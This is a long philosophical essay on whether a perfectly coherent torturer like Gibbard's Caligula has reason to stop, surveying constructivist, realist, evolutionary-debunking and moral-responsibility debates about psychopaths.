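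The shared values would rule out Caligula only if they included concern for other people. Perfectionists traditionally hold that a good life consists in developing one's characteristic abilities. If everyone had reason to do that, Caligula would have reason to improve his memory and judgement, which would make him better at torture. A Humean who counted concern for others among these abilities would have to show that nobody could value anything without it.

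### Agents who need other agents

Drawing on the German philosophers Fichte and Hegel, Samuel argues that nobody can be an agent alone. Korsgaard thinks a person can first gain some distance from her own desires and then discover that others matter. Samuel thinks she gains that distance only because other people challenge her. A small boy who reaches for the last potato may find the cupboard locked, or his sister may object. The lock only blocks him, but his sister has a view about who should have the potato, so he can begin to ask whether he should have it.

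Recognising someone, in Samuel's sense, means treating her as having some authority over what matters, even if she sometimes gets it wrong. The recognition must also be mutual. Samuel imagines spotting a friend across a park while she spots his reflection in a restaurant window. Neither knows that the other has seen them, so they do not yet share anything.

If Samuel is right, Caligula could not have learned to reflect on his desires without granting some authority to other people, perhaps a nurse or a tutor. This counts against Hopster's suggestion that a coherent torturer might come from a distant possible world, at least if the torturer had no social life there. It does not rule out a coherent torturer who grew up among people.

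Samuel doubts that any determinate morality follows from mutual recognition. He compares mutual recognition to the human capacity for language, which becomes English in one place and Mandarin in another. It likewise takes shape in particular families, courts and religions, and people's rights and duties depend on how those institutions developed. He also notes that early American Jesuits baptised people they enslaved, recognising them as human but still treating them with great injustice.

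Samuel also does not think that an agent must stand in such relations at every moment. Caligula could therefore learn to reason from his tutor and exchange favours with his generals, yet torture prisoners at other times. To rule this out, a Kantian would have to show that recognising the tutor commits Caligula to recognising the prisoners. Gibbard found the same gap in Korsgaard's argument.

### Why be an agent?

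David Enoch raises a different problem in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006). Even if philosophers proved that every agent must value humanity, someone could reply that he is a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim from which the norms are supposed to follow. He performs "shmactions" rather than actions, and he wants to know why the proof should matter to him. Similarly, someone who moves chess pieces around to make pretty patterns is not playing chess, but that gives her no reason to start trying for checkmate.

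Defenders of Korsgaard's approach answer that people can give up chess but not agency. Luca Ferrero points out that a person has to deliberate even about whether to go on being an agent, and deliberating is something agents do. A shmagent who asks for a reason to be an agent is already behaving like one.

Enoch replied in "Shmagency Revisited" (2011) that being unable to leave a practice does not give anyone a reason to meet its standards. If a spell made it impossible for a man to stop playing chess, he could still wonder whether he had any reason to win. Enoch added that the challenge does not require a real shmagent who can state it consistently. A philosopher can raise it to test the theory, and the theory's defenders still need to answer it.

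This is a strong reply to anyone who treats inescapability as a reason in itself. It is less of a problem for Humean constructivists defending their own theory, because they also start from the standpoint of agents and don't think a person needs a further reason to occupy it.

Caligula raises a more basic difficulty about what kind of agency is inescapable. He cannot avoid deliberating, but he deliberates about whom to torture. If agency means only acting on considerations that one takes to be reasons, it is very hard to escape, but nobody has shown that it includes respect for humanity. If it includes that respect by definition, Caligula has escaped it, although he still makes plans and gives orders. Samuel reports a near-consensus that nothing substantive follows from a conception of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial.

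A Kantian who chooses the richer definition can still say that no agent could be like Caligula. But a man exactly like him would still be possible, and the Kantian would just not call him an agent. This exclusion would be more drastic than Hopster's, which leaves Caligula an agent in the ordinary sense.

### Bad agents and non-agents

Lindeman's *Constitutivism without Normative Thresholds* (2017) gives a reason to resist that exclusion. Constitutivists explain the standards for a thing by what it is to be that kind of thing, so they must allow for bad examples of the kind. Peter Railton observed that a metal sample with atomic number 82 is not defective gold, because it isn't gold at all. If agency required respect for humanity in the way gold requires a particular atomic number, no agent could lack that respect, and so there would be no agents to criticise for lacking it.

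Korsgaard and others avoid this by treating success as a matter of degree and holding that a thing must meet its standards at least minimally to count as the kind of thing it is. A leaky house is a bad house, but one that leaks and crumbles enough is no longer a house. Similarly, a mildly selfish man would be a poor agent, while Caligula might be so poor an agent that he was not one at all.

Lindeman rejects such thresholds. People do not become spouses by being good at marriage, and a husband remains a husband until a divorce or a death, however badly he behaves. She also describes an abandoned house that is about to fall below the supposed minimum. Just as it acquires one more defect, a passing witch raises a wind that holds it up. On the threshold view it is no longer a house, yet it is still standing. Lindeman concludes that houses cease to exist by collapsing, which their defects may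 cause, and not simply by getting worse.

Lindeman adds that thresholds weaken the standards they are meant to support. If a house stopped being a house once it leaked badly enough, the demand that it keep out the rain would no longer apply. She does not discuss Caligula, but the same point applies to a theory on which extreme cruelty disqualifies someone from being an agent. On such a theory, the requirement not to torture would stop applying to a cruel man once he became cruel enough.

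If Lindeman is right, a being can fall far below the standards of agency and still be an agent. It does not follow that every strange being is an agent, but something other than how well a being meets those standards must determine which beings are. She suggests looking at a thing's history and function. A heart too diseased to pump blood is still a heart because of how hearts came to exist and what they are for. Lindeman leaves open how to apply this to agents, but a man whose ability to deliberate developed in the ordinary way would be a natural candidate for agency, whatever he now deliberates about.

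### Charity in interpretation

The arguments from agency assume we can describe Caligula's values before asking whether they are consistent. Donald Davidson's work on interpretation raises a prior question about what entitles us to attribute those values to him.

Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets people whose language she does not know. She has to work out their meanings and beliefs together, from what they say and do. If she allowed that they might be wrong about nearly everything, any translation would fit. She must therefore assume that most of their beliefs are true and reasonably consistent by her own standards. Davidson called this the principle of charity. He thought that a creature whose beliefs no interpreter could make sense of would not have beliefs at all.

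He later extended the idea to values. An interpreter has to assume that people mostly want things she can see some point in wanting, because otherwise she could not tell what they were trying to do. If a stranger appears to want only to be cold, hungry and alone, the interpreter has probably misunderstood him.

But charity applies to a person's attitudes as a whole and leaves room for particular disagreements. An interpreter at Caligula's palace would see that he eats when he is hungry and complains when his bath is cold. He also knows that burns hurt and that people try to avoid them, which is why he has people burned with hot irons. The interpreter needs this large body of agreement to recognise what he is doing as torture, and once she has it, she can easily attribute one appalling value to him.

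A man who cared about nothing except torture would be harder to interpret, but not impossible. He would still have many ordinary preferences as means to that end, such as eating to keep up his strength and protecting his eyes so that he could see his victims. If his beliefs were normal and his choices consistently served that end, an interpreter would have better evidence that torture was his aim than that he secretly had another.

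### Wanting a saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe asked in *Intention* (1957) whether a person could want just anything. She imagined someone saying, "I want a saucer of mud," and adding that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. A listener who took this seriously would try to find out what the speaker saw in the mud. It might be a symbol of something, or he might enjoy the smell. Anscombe held that talk of wanting makes sense only if the person sees the object as desirable in some way.

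Whether a want seems intelligible can depend on how much the listener knows. Samuel uses the example of the saucer of mud and imagines someone treating it as holy. Most people would be baffled, but a Hindu might suppose that the mud came from the bank of the Ganges. Initial bafflement therefore does not prove that the want makes no sense.

Anscombe requires that a person see something desirable in what he wants, but not that it be morally good. Caligula meets this requirement because he tortures for fun. We may find this revolting, but we understand it, much as we understand a boy who pulls the legs off a spider. If someone asked Caligula what was fun about it, he could mention his sense of power or the look on his victim's face.

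Anscombe even considered Satan's line in *Paradise Lost*, "Evil be thou my good". If Satan says that the good of a thing is that it is bad, we can ask what is good about its being bad. He might answer that he refuses to submit and regards goodness as slavish. Anscombe thought this answer could be intelligible. If Satan's position makes sense, Caligula's more ordinary pleasure in cruelty surely does too.

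### The man who turns on radios

In "Putting Rationality in Its Place", Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he finds turned off. He has no further purpose in doing this, such as hearing music or the news or avoiding silence. Quinn argued that this disposition, however strong or stable, gives him no reason to turn the radios on.

Quinn argues against the idea that a mere disposition can make an action reasonable. He does not say that the state is impossible, so his example is a stronger objection to certain theories of reasons than to claim 3. It would apply to a Caligula who hurt people as mechanically as Quinn's man turns on radios. Such a Caligula might have no reason to torture, but he also would not fit Gibbard's description, because he would not judge that he had a reason.

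Humean constructivists can accept Quinn's verdict on the radios, because they derive reasons from an agent's judgements about what counts in favour of what, and a bare urge is not a judgement. They would disagree with Quinn if the man sincerely judged that a radio's silence was a reason to turn it on but could not say what was good about doing so. An interpreter might reasonably doubt that he meant it. Caligula's judgement does not raise the same doubt, since he connects torture with enjoyment, as other people connect it with pain.

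### What caring involves

A person can also be wrong about what he cares about. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2019) holds that our reasons depend on our present concerns, but argues that anger, fear, temptation and social pressure can make us misjudge those concerns and mistake a passing desire for something we really value.

Shemmer's example is Ilya, a 20-year-old about to go on a road trip with friends. He expects them to urge him to drive faster. He will have hours at the wheel to think it over, but this may not help, because under pressure he may start from a false idea of how much his safety matters to him. He decides in advance to give his future reasons extra weight, and to protect that decision as a constitution protects a law from a simple majority.

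This can explain some cruelty. A young prison guard who joins in a beating because his colleagues are watching may tell himself that he enjoys it, and may be mistaken about what matters to him. If so, his own standards give him reason to stop. He might reflect for a long time without discovering his mistake while he remained among the same colleagues.

But Shemmer does not argue that nobody could truly care about cruelty, and his account doesn't support that conclusion. Gibbard's Caligula has no false beliefs about non-normative facts, including facts about his own mind. He doesn't mistake a mood or the approval of his courtiers for a lasting concern, so he is right when he says that he cares about torture.

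### Tuesdays and torture

Future Tuesday indifference is a better target for these arguments. Parfit's man can't say why it matters whether a pain falls on a Tuesday or a Wednesday. A charitable interpreter would first look for a religious vow or a belief that something protects him on Tuesdays, but the example rules out such explanations.

Disregard for the future in general is much easier to understand. Shemmer describes a young mountaineer who leaps from rock to rock along a cliff without caring that he might end up in a wheelchair. People vary widely in how much they care about the future, and Shemmer thinks we do not usually regard those differences as irrational. The mountaineer also enjoys the view and the feeling of freedom. Parfit's man gains nothing comparable from his attitude, which depends on the name of the day.

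Even so, an interpreter could test for this attitude by offering him hundreds of choices between pains on different days. If he always ignored pain on Tuesdays, she might conclude that he really had the attitude, or only that something odd disposed him to choose as if he did. Anscombe's and Quinn's examples give some support to the second conclusion, because he sees nothing good in what he chooses.

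The interpreter would not need hundreds of trials to understand Caligula. People have gone to public executions for entertainment, and schoolchildren know what a bully gets out of bullying. A Caligula who took no pleasure in torture and saw no point in it would be baffling, but he would not be torturing people for fun. Claim 3 requires only one possible coherent Caligula, and one who enjoys torture is easy enough to understand.

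## The view that Caligula is a moral agent in error

Moral realists can accept that a coherent Caligula is possible and still say that the requirement not to torture binds him. They must then reject claim 2, that a requirement binds an agent only if it follows from that agent's standpoint. On this view, Caligula's judgements are mistaken even though they are perfectly consistent with one another.

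### Truths that do not depend on attitudes

Shafer-Landau (2012), in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, explicitly states that realists hold moral truths to be independent of anyone's attitudes, including those of idealised agents. This covers Caligula's attitudes, since ideal coherence is one way of idealising an agent.

Realists accept that attitudes can make a difference to what is true. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, gives the example of the claim that Hitler was morally depraved, which would have been false if he had valued peace and human rights. Realists add that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever he or anyone else thought about it. Similarly, a realist can agree that torture is bad partly because the victim hates what is happening to her. The realist holds that her hatred gives Caligula a reason to stop,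 whatever he or anyone else thinks about that.

### The argument from agony

Derek Parfit, who invented the man indifferent to future Tuesdays, became the best-known defender of this kind of realism about reasons. In *On What Matters* (2011) he argued that what it is like to be in agony, as when burnt or whipped, gives a person reason to want to avoid it. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit’s Case against Subjectivism*, sets out the argument that Parfit built on this and called decisive. Parfit argues that we have reasons now to avoid future agony, and that subjective theories, which derive a person's reasons from their own desires or similar attitudes, cannot account for this. He concludes that all such theories are false.

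The second premise is based on the thought that someone might not care at all about his future agony, even after calm and informed reflection. A subjective theory seems to imply that he has no reason to avoid it.

Sobel accepts the first premise, and the second is easier to dispute. A subjectivist could count the desires a person will have later. When the hot iron touches him, he will certainly want it to stop, and perhaps that future desire gives him a reason today. But this requires a rule that future desires count now, and Street's rules of valuing do not include one.

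The argument is about a person's own agony, and Caligula may take care to avoid his. To show that he is in error about his victims, the realist must also claim that one person's agony gives other people reason not to cause it. If agony is worth avoiding because of what it is like, then a victim's agony is worth avoiding too, because it feels the same. Caligula can reply that the agony is not his, and he can give Korsgaard the same reply.

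This answer is less of a problem for a realist than for a Kantian, because the realist is not trying to show that Caligula is inconsistent. Parfit thought that people know basic truths about reasons by thinking about them, much as they know that one and two make three. Such a truth does not have to follow from anything Caligula already accepts. Someone who doubts that such truths exist will feel that the realist has only asserted the conclusion, and I don't think the agony argument itself removes that doubt.

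### Chappell's reply to Street

The same disagreement arises over the man who is indifferent to his suffering on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* poses a dilemma for Street's version of this man, Indy, who stays detached from pain on Tuesdays. Suppose Indy must choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday that he will mistake for a Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he is sensibly minimizing his suffering, but he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent, but he no longer seems reasonable.

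Chappell makes plain that he relies on intuition to conclude that genuine indifference is irrational, so a Humean can still insist that a man who chooses to suffer on Tuesday has reason to do so. But the dilemma removes one way to make that verdict easier to accept. Indy seemed sane because he did not really suffer on Tuesdays, whereas Caligula's victims suffer as much as they appear to, and Caligula knows and relies on this.

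### Why realists count the verdict as an advantage

Realists can keep the other three claims. They do not have to show that cruelty is incoherent, or exclude Caligula from moral agency to protect the requirement. They can likewise treat Marta, who sees nothing wrong with torturing a burglar, as a moral agent who is mistaken on one point. If a reformed Caligula thinks that he had reason to stop, they can say he is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers regard Humeanism's verdict on Caligula as a serious disadvantage of the theory.

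David Enoch offers a different kind of argument in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). When two friends merely prefer different things, such as tennis and the cinema, they should settle the matter impartially, perhaps by taking turns. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* applies the idea to two people who find a stray dog. One wants to look after it while they search for the owner, and the other wants to torture it. The first should not seek a compromise. If moral conflicts were merely differences in preference, a compromise would be appropriate, so Enoch concludes that they are not.

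By the same reasoning, a guard who finds Caligula torturing a prisoner should not offer to let him do it every other day. A Humean can agree. The rule that people should settle conflicts between preferences impartially is itself a moral rule, and on Street's theory it binds the guard only if it follows from the guard's own standpoint. If he cares more about the prisoner than about being fair to Caligula, he has reason to refuse any bargain. Enoch's argument is stronger against someone who thinks the rule applies to all preferences alike.

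### What an intuition about one case can show

The intuition that Caligula is mistaken carries some weight, since the case was designed to distinguish the theories. In *Why I am an Objectivist about Ethics (And Why You Are, Too)*, Enoch finds the thought that morality is objective almost irresistible, but he treats this as only a starting point and allows that argument may force people to revise their beliefs. He proposes three tests to reveal a commitment to objectivity. One is to consider whether, for instance, discrimination against women would still be wrong if everybody approved of it, and most people answer that it would. Enoch recognises that passing such tests does not prove that morality is objective. People also take their religious beliefs to be objectively true, and many of those beliefs must be false because they contradict one another.

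The imagined Caligula is also weak evidence against Humean constructivism by himself, especially if readers picture him inaccurately, as Street suspects. The evidence is stronger for someone who also thinks that Parfit's man, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, has reason to care about that pain, and that a coherent man who cares nothing for strangers has reason to save a drowning child. To that person, Humean constructivism seems to give the wrong answer in several cases.

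But several intuitions are no better than one if they all come from the same unreliable source, and Street argues that realists have to worry about this.

### Street's evolutionary dilemma

Street begins by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Creatures that took danger as a reason to approach, or that felt called upon to attack their young, left few descendants. People in very different cultures judge that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Hardly anyone judges the opposite. Chimpanzees seem to have similar tendencies, such as helping those who have shared food with them.

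Street thinks selection gave people simpler inclinations, which they can notice and resist, rather than finished moral judgements. She argues that if those inclinations had been very different, people would have ended up with very different judgements. If human beings had evolved more like lions, for example, men might feel called upon to kill other men's infants, and the mothers might not hold it against them. She grants that the evolutionary story is partly speculative and says her argument depends on its being roughly right.

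A realist then has to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to moral truths that are independent of everyone's attitudes. Street considers two answers.

If there is no relation, selection has shaped people's values without regard to the truth. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might arrive, but it would be absurd to count on it. Most of our moral judgements would probably be false, and Caligula's critics would have no better grounds for confidence than he has.

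If there is a relation, the realist will probably say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Parfit suggested that human beings were selected for their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street treats this tracking hypothesis as a scientific one and thinks another explanation is better. Returning favours helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce because it led others to help them again. The judgement that one ought to return favours made them do so, much as a reflex pulls a hand off a hot stove. This explanation works whether or not the judgement is true. Street argues that it is more economical and clearer than the tracking hypothesis, and better explains why people make these judgements rather than others.

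Constructivists can accept the simpler explanation, because on their view the values came first and truths about reasons depend on them.

If the argument succeeds, it leaves realists with the conclusion that nobody has moral knowledge, as Shafer-Landau points out. It does not show that realism is false. Caligula might in fact have reason to stop, but a realist would have no warrant for asserting that he does.

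### Pain as a possible exception

Street offers a second dilemma about pain, where realists seem well placed to resist her argument. Realists can define pain either as a sensation that a person might enjoy or as one that the sufferer necessarily sees as something to avoid.

On the first definition, a miracle drug could make a patient with a broken leg enjoy the sensation. He would still have reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but it is hard to believe that the sensation itself would give him a reason to end it. On the second definition, pain is always bad for the sufferer only because the definition includes the sufferer's dislike, so its badness depends on an attitude.

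Parfit had already come close to the second option. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, he says that all pains, in the sense that matters morally, are unwanted when people experience them. This fits his later realism if the attitude that makes something a pain is separate from the attitudes that might give someone a reason to prevent it. The victim's dislike makes her sensation a pain, and the realist claims that her pain gives Caligula a reason to prevent it, whatever his own attitudes.

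Street concentrates on reasons to avoid one's own pain because she thinks realism is hardest to attack there, and she expects her doubts to extend to other people's pain. Her second dilemma does not extend so easily, because a reason that depends on the victim's attitudes may still be independent of Caligula's. Her first dilemma does, since the realist still has to explain how people who evolved to care mostly about themselves, their relatives and their allies could know that a stranger's pain gives them a reason.

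### Can reflection correct for evolution?

Shafer-Landau sets out the evolutionary argument in more formal steps than its supporters usually do. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. If moral realism is true and evolution has thoroughly shaped our moral faculties to favour some beliefs over others, it would be a massive coincidence if those faculties were reliable.
2. If it would be a massive coincidence, then without independent confirmation we have decisive reason to think they are unreliable.
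3. There is no independent confirmation, because we can check moral beliefs only against other moral beliefs.
4. Evolution has thoroughly shaped our moral faculties in this way.
5. So if moral realism is true, we have decisive reason to think our moral faculties are unreliable.

His main reply is that a distorting influence need not be the only influence. Abolitionists in the American South grew up among people who defended slavery and still saw that it was wrong. If people can correct for the pressures of their own society, critics of realism need to show why people could not also correct for evolutionary pressures. He also mentions moral beliefs that do not seem to help anyone reproduce, such as the belief that we should show compassion to vulnerable strangers. A realist could try to check other moral beliefs against these, which include the concern for strangers that Caligula lacks.

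Street anticipated this reply. She argues that people can reflect on a value only by relying on other values, so if evolution has contaminated all of them, reflection can't correct them. Shafer-Landau accepts this, but denies that anyone has shown that all of them are contaminated. He also concedes that even beliefs with no survival value might be indirect products of evolution.

His second reply compares morality with perception. We are confident that evolution gave us fairly reliable eyesight because creatures that failed to see cliffs fell off them. But we know this only by trusting some of what we see. He argues that if critics of realism may rely on perception to defend perception, realists may rely on some moral beliefs to defend morality. The comparison is fair up to a point, but one difference helps Street. We can't explain why we see cliffs without mentioning cliffs, but she can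 explain why we condemn cruelty without mentioning that cruelty is wrong.

Enoch accepts in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* that realists must explain how people have access to normative truths. His own explanation starts from the assumption that survival is, in general, good. Selection pushed people towards judgements that promote survival, so those judgements tend to be true, although neither the truths nor the judgements cause the other. Street's followers will object that he has assumed a moral belief of the kind in question. Even if we grant that survival is good, this does little to show that Caligula has a reason to spare a stranger he does not need.

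Later work has not settled the dispute. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking hypothesis fail. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, denies that moral reflection is autonomous in the way the appeal to reflection requires. *Reason monolithism* (2023) concludes that T. M. Scanlon's realism, which does without a tracking relation, escapes the dilemma as Street stated it but runs into another version. Realists therefore have several replies, but none that their critics have had to accept, and the confident verdict that Caligula is mistaken is only as secure as the best of these replies.

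### Mistaken but perhaps not responsible

Even if the realists are right that Caligula has reason to stop, he may have no way of finding this out. No argument from his own values can lead him there. A realist like Parfit can say that Caligula might simply see the truth if he thought about his victim's agony, but Caligula has already thought about it a great deal. Either he has an ability to see such truths and it has failed, or he lacks the ability, and we cannot tell which from realism alone.

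Caligula might also rely on other people's testimony, as a colour-blind man can learn which of his socks are red by asking someone. He knows that almost everyone thinks he has reason to stop, and if there are independent moral facts, that agreement may be evidence about them. But he also knows how evolution shaped the opinions of the people who condemn him. If Street's argument is sound, he can reasonably discount those opinions; otherwise, he has a harder time explaining why he ignores them.

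If neither route is open to him, his error does not show that he is responsible. Suppose a man with no sense of smell serves his guests spoiled milk, and nothing else could have warned him that it was spoiled. He mistakenly believes it is fresh, but it would be unfair to blame him for serving it.

Realists therefore need a standard of moral agency as well as a theory of reasons. Giving up claim 2 makes it consistent to say that Caligula is a moral agent, but it does not show that he is one. If a moral agent must know right from wrong, the realists' verdict that he is in error makes this standard harder for him to meet. He does not know that torture is wrong, since he believes the opposite, and knows only that other people call it wrong. If understanding moral rules is not enough for moral agency, realists may have to agree with Hopster that Caligula is not a moral agent, while maintaining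 that he had reason to stop.

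## Whether someone blind to moral reasons can be responsible

If Caligula cannot see his victims' pain as a reason to stop, he may have the same sort of excuse as the man who could not smell that his milk was spoiled. Philosophers have debated such excuses for decades, mostly in discussing psychopaths and people with brutal upbringings. Their arguments could help someone who wants to exclude Caligula from moral agency, because if people who cannot respond to moral reasons are never responsible for ignoring them, he can be excluded without relying on constructivism.

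### A dictator's son

In a 1987 article, Susan Wolf described JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator called Jo the First. Jo lets the boy follow him through his working day, and JoJo grows up admiring his father and sharing his values. As an adult, he sends people to prison, to torture chambers or to their deaths on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, his answer is an emphatic yes. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) examine the case in detail in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*.

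Wolf aimed the example at theories on which a person is responsible for any action that comes from his deepest values or desires. These theories explain why a kleptomaniac who hates her urge to steal is not fully responsible for stealing. JoJo has no such conflict, so the theories imply that he is responsible. Wolf finds this doubtful, because it is unclear whether anyone with his childhood could have turned out differently. She thinks that responsibility requires sanity, which on her account includes the ability to know right from wrong, and that JoJo lacks it. She does not require people to create their own characters, which nobody can do. She suggests that Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists were also less than fully responsible if their societies gave them mistaken values they could not help having.

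Faraci and Shoemaker noticed that their students needed a lot of coaching before they would excuse JoJo, so they ran a survey at Bowling Green State University. Each student read one of three versions of the story and rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), with 30 students per version. When the story left out his childhood, the average rating was 5.8. When it described the childhood and a country cut off from the outside world, the average fell to 4.77. In the third version, JoJo spent a year abroad at 21 and saw rulers treat their subjects with respect. The average was 4.93, which did not differ significantly from 4.77.

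So JoJo's childhood reduced the blame but did not remove it, and Wolf cannot assume that most people share her intuition. The survey is weaker evidence about the year abroad because, as Faraci and Shoemaker acknowledge, groups of 30 could easily miss a modest effect. The students' willingness to blame JoJo also does not show that he deserves it.

Faraci and Shoemaker also object that JoJo may be ignorant of right and wrong but still able to learn the difference. A woman who has never heard Portuguese does not know the language, but she can still learn it. Caligula, by contrast, has heard every argument against torture and followed each one to the end, so more exposure would not help him.

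Another objection is that the sanity requirement assumes a disputed view of moral facts. According to Faraci and Shoemaker, Wolf treats these facts as part of the world, where any sane person can recognise them, and constructivists deny this. *Commentary on "Sanity and Irresponsibility"* reports a related complaint by Wilson, who agrees that responsible people must be sane but thinks that Wolf's test assumes a particular theory of right and wrong. He would test for practical rationality instead.

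Caligula would easily pass Wilson's test. He would fail Wolf's if torture is wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, but a Humean constructivist cannot claim that it is. Wolf's requirement is therefore most useful to realists, but they can say that Caligula has reason to stop without excluding him from moral agency.

### Demands that cannot get through

Gary Watson offers a ground for exemption that relies less on moral facts. He separates two kinds of responsibility. An action is attributable to someone if it expresses his values and so reflects on his character. He is accountable for it if other people can properly demand that he act otherwise and resent him when he doesn't. *Psychopaths and Symmetry* (Talbert 2021) explains that Watson thinks psychopaths are cruel and not merely dangerous, because they reflect on what they do and may relish it. But he does not think they are accountable,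 because holding someone to a moral demand makes sense only if he is capable of mutual recognition, and psychopaths are not. Watson regards resentment as the beginning of communication, even if the victim says nothing, and a psychopath could not take in what is being communicated.

In this debate, Talbert and his opponent Dana Nelkin both use "psychopath" to mean an idealised figure, a generally rational person who cannot see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. This description very nearly fits Gibbard's Caligula.

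Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, summarises David Shoemaker's argument that a psychopath is not morally responsible for ignoring reasons that exist because another person makes a claim on him. A man has such a reason when a woman on a crowded tram asks him to get off her foot. Shoemaker holds that a psychopath can understand her feelings in a detached way but does not share them, which makes him insensitive to reasons of this kind. He may still be criminally responsible, because he can see that breaking the law is bad for him.

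Finlay thinks the argument depends on an ambiguity. A man who understands other people's feelings should be able to work out which considerations they treat as moral reasons. If he is merely unmoved by those considerations, that seems too weak an excuse, since plenty of ordinary wrongdoers are unmoved as well. Shoemaker could answer that recognising a reason involves giving it weight in deciding what to do, which the psychopath never does. Finlay replies that this does not fit the experiments, in which psychopaths make mistakes even though they seem to be reporting what normal people think. He concludes that real psychopaths often fail to understand what others feel, and that this sometimes excuses them.

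Caligula cannot claim this excuse, because he knows exactly what the woman on the rack is feeling. If he is exempt, it must be because he is unable to treat her pain as a reason against torturing her. Watson and Shoemaker can say that this inability sets him apart from the ordinary wrongdoer, who might still respond to reproach.

### An anthropologist among the rules

Neil Levy (not the Levy who criticised Street) argues in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014) that psychopaths should be blamed less even if they know what morality requires. He holds that blame should match the moral content of an action, which depends on what the agent intended and which facts the agent took to be relevant. Someone who sees a moral reason and sets it aside shows more ill will than someone who never registers it.

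Levy compares the psychopath to an anthropologist who has learned the rules of an alien community but does not think they bind her. If we ignore any moral reason she may have not to upset her hosts, she shows very little ill will when she breaks one of their rules. Levy then imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who fails to help hunt for a runaway. The psychopath has broken a rule that his neighbours regard as moral, but nobody should blame him for it. Breaking a rule that really is moral looks the same to him, so Levy concludes that he deserves much less than full blame for that too.

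The psychopath can see one difference between the two cases, which is that somebody is getting hurt in one of them. Levy accepts that the psychopath may know this and deliberately ignore it, but argues that he does not ignore it as a moral reason. The same is true of Caligula.

Levy's other argument is about what it means to harm a person. People have plans and projects, and killing someone cuts these short. Levy thinks a person can understand this only if they can vividly imagine their own past and future, which many psychopaths do badly. He cites a murderer who said his victim had "learned a hard lesson about life". Caligula, by contrast, plans well, and he may pick out a poet for torture because she has an unfinished book. If failing to understand other people's lives reduces blame, Caligula has a weaker excuse than the psychopaths Levy describes.

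### Contempt without moral concepts

T. M. Scanlon, Angela Smith and Talbert reject Watson's separation of the two kinds of responsibility, holding that if cruelty is attributable to someone, he is accountable for it. Talbert argues that a psychopath can judge that wanting a beer is a reason to rob a shop and that the shopkeeper's injuries are no reason to hold back. This judgement expresses contempt for the shopkeeper, even if the robber has no moral concepts. On Scanlon's account, blaming someone means recognising that his attitudes have damaged one's relations with him and changing one's own attitudes to match, so the shopkeeper can blame the robber without expecting him to listen.

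Everyday blame gives this view some support. Gunnemyr and Touborg (2023), in *You Just Didn't Care Enough*, consider a man who forgets his best friend's birthday because he does not care as he should. He is blameworthy although he did not know at the time that he was doing anything wrong. In such cases we blame someone partly because he failed to notice. Watson can answer that this man could have noticed and will probably see the point of his friend's complaint.

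To test how much the ability to recognize moral reasons matters, Talbert imagines two people who injure you to get what they want. Neither stops to think whether it is justified. One could have seen that it was wrong, while the other is a psychopath and could not. Both foresee the same injury and act for the same reasons. Talbert does not believe that an unused ability can make resentment appropriate towards one and not the other.

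Watson's example of Psychlops shows why judging in this way may not be enough for contempt. Psychlops is a creature that can only judge what tastes good. If it eats somebody, it has in a sense judged that his death does not matter, but it is too simple to be malicious. Watson allows that human psychopaths are far more sophisticated. They live among us as colleagues, rivals and relatives, and they can oppose other people's aims simply because those aims are other people's. Caligula fits this description even better than the robber, who would have been just as happy to rob an empty shop.

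Nelkin is not persuaded, because she sees a large gap between failing to respect someone and disrespecting him. She describes a psychopath who happens to enjoy beer, car chases and seeing other people have a good time. He may give them pleasure, but Nelkin would not call him kind, because he does nothing for their sake. She concludes by symmetry that a psychopath who enjoys other people's pain is not cruel. To be cruel, he would also need to make a judgement with moral content, for example that his victim's moral standing is not a good enough reason to stop.

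Talbert answers that people are often grateful to a stranger who helps them and then says it was his pleasure, even if they believe him. He suggests that even if gratitude and resentment strictly require more, closely related feelings do not. This reply narrows the dispute. Talbert might need only a feeling that is just like resentment but does not assume that the wrongdoer could have understood moral reasons, and Nelkin might be able to allow that.

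His other reply is more damaging. Nelkin says that the worst indifference is being aware of a moral fact and not caring. That requires actual awareness, not just the capacity for it. But many ordinary wrongdoers do not realise at the time that they are acting wrongly, so her argument may excuse them as well as the psychopath.

### Where the two sides part

Both sides can agree on everything about a psychopath's mind and still disagree about blaming him, because they disagree about what resentment involves. Watson thinks a woman who resents a man treats him as someone who could answer her. Talbert thinks she may only be judging that he deliberately and without justification treated her in a way she did not deserve, which can be true even if he will never answer.

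Caligula is a harder case for both sides than a psychopath with no moral concepts, because he can use the word "wrong" accurately and can state his victim's complaint better than she can.

| View | Is the idealised psychopath cruel? | May his victims resent him? | Applied to Caligula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelkin | No | No | He can be cruel if grasping a moral claim does not require accepting it. |
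| Watson | Yes | No | He is cruel, but not accountable if understanding a demand is not enough for being able to take it up. |
| Scanlon, Smith and Talbert | Yes | Yes | He is cruel and blameworthy. |

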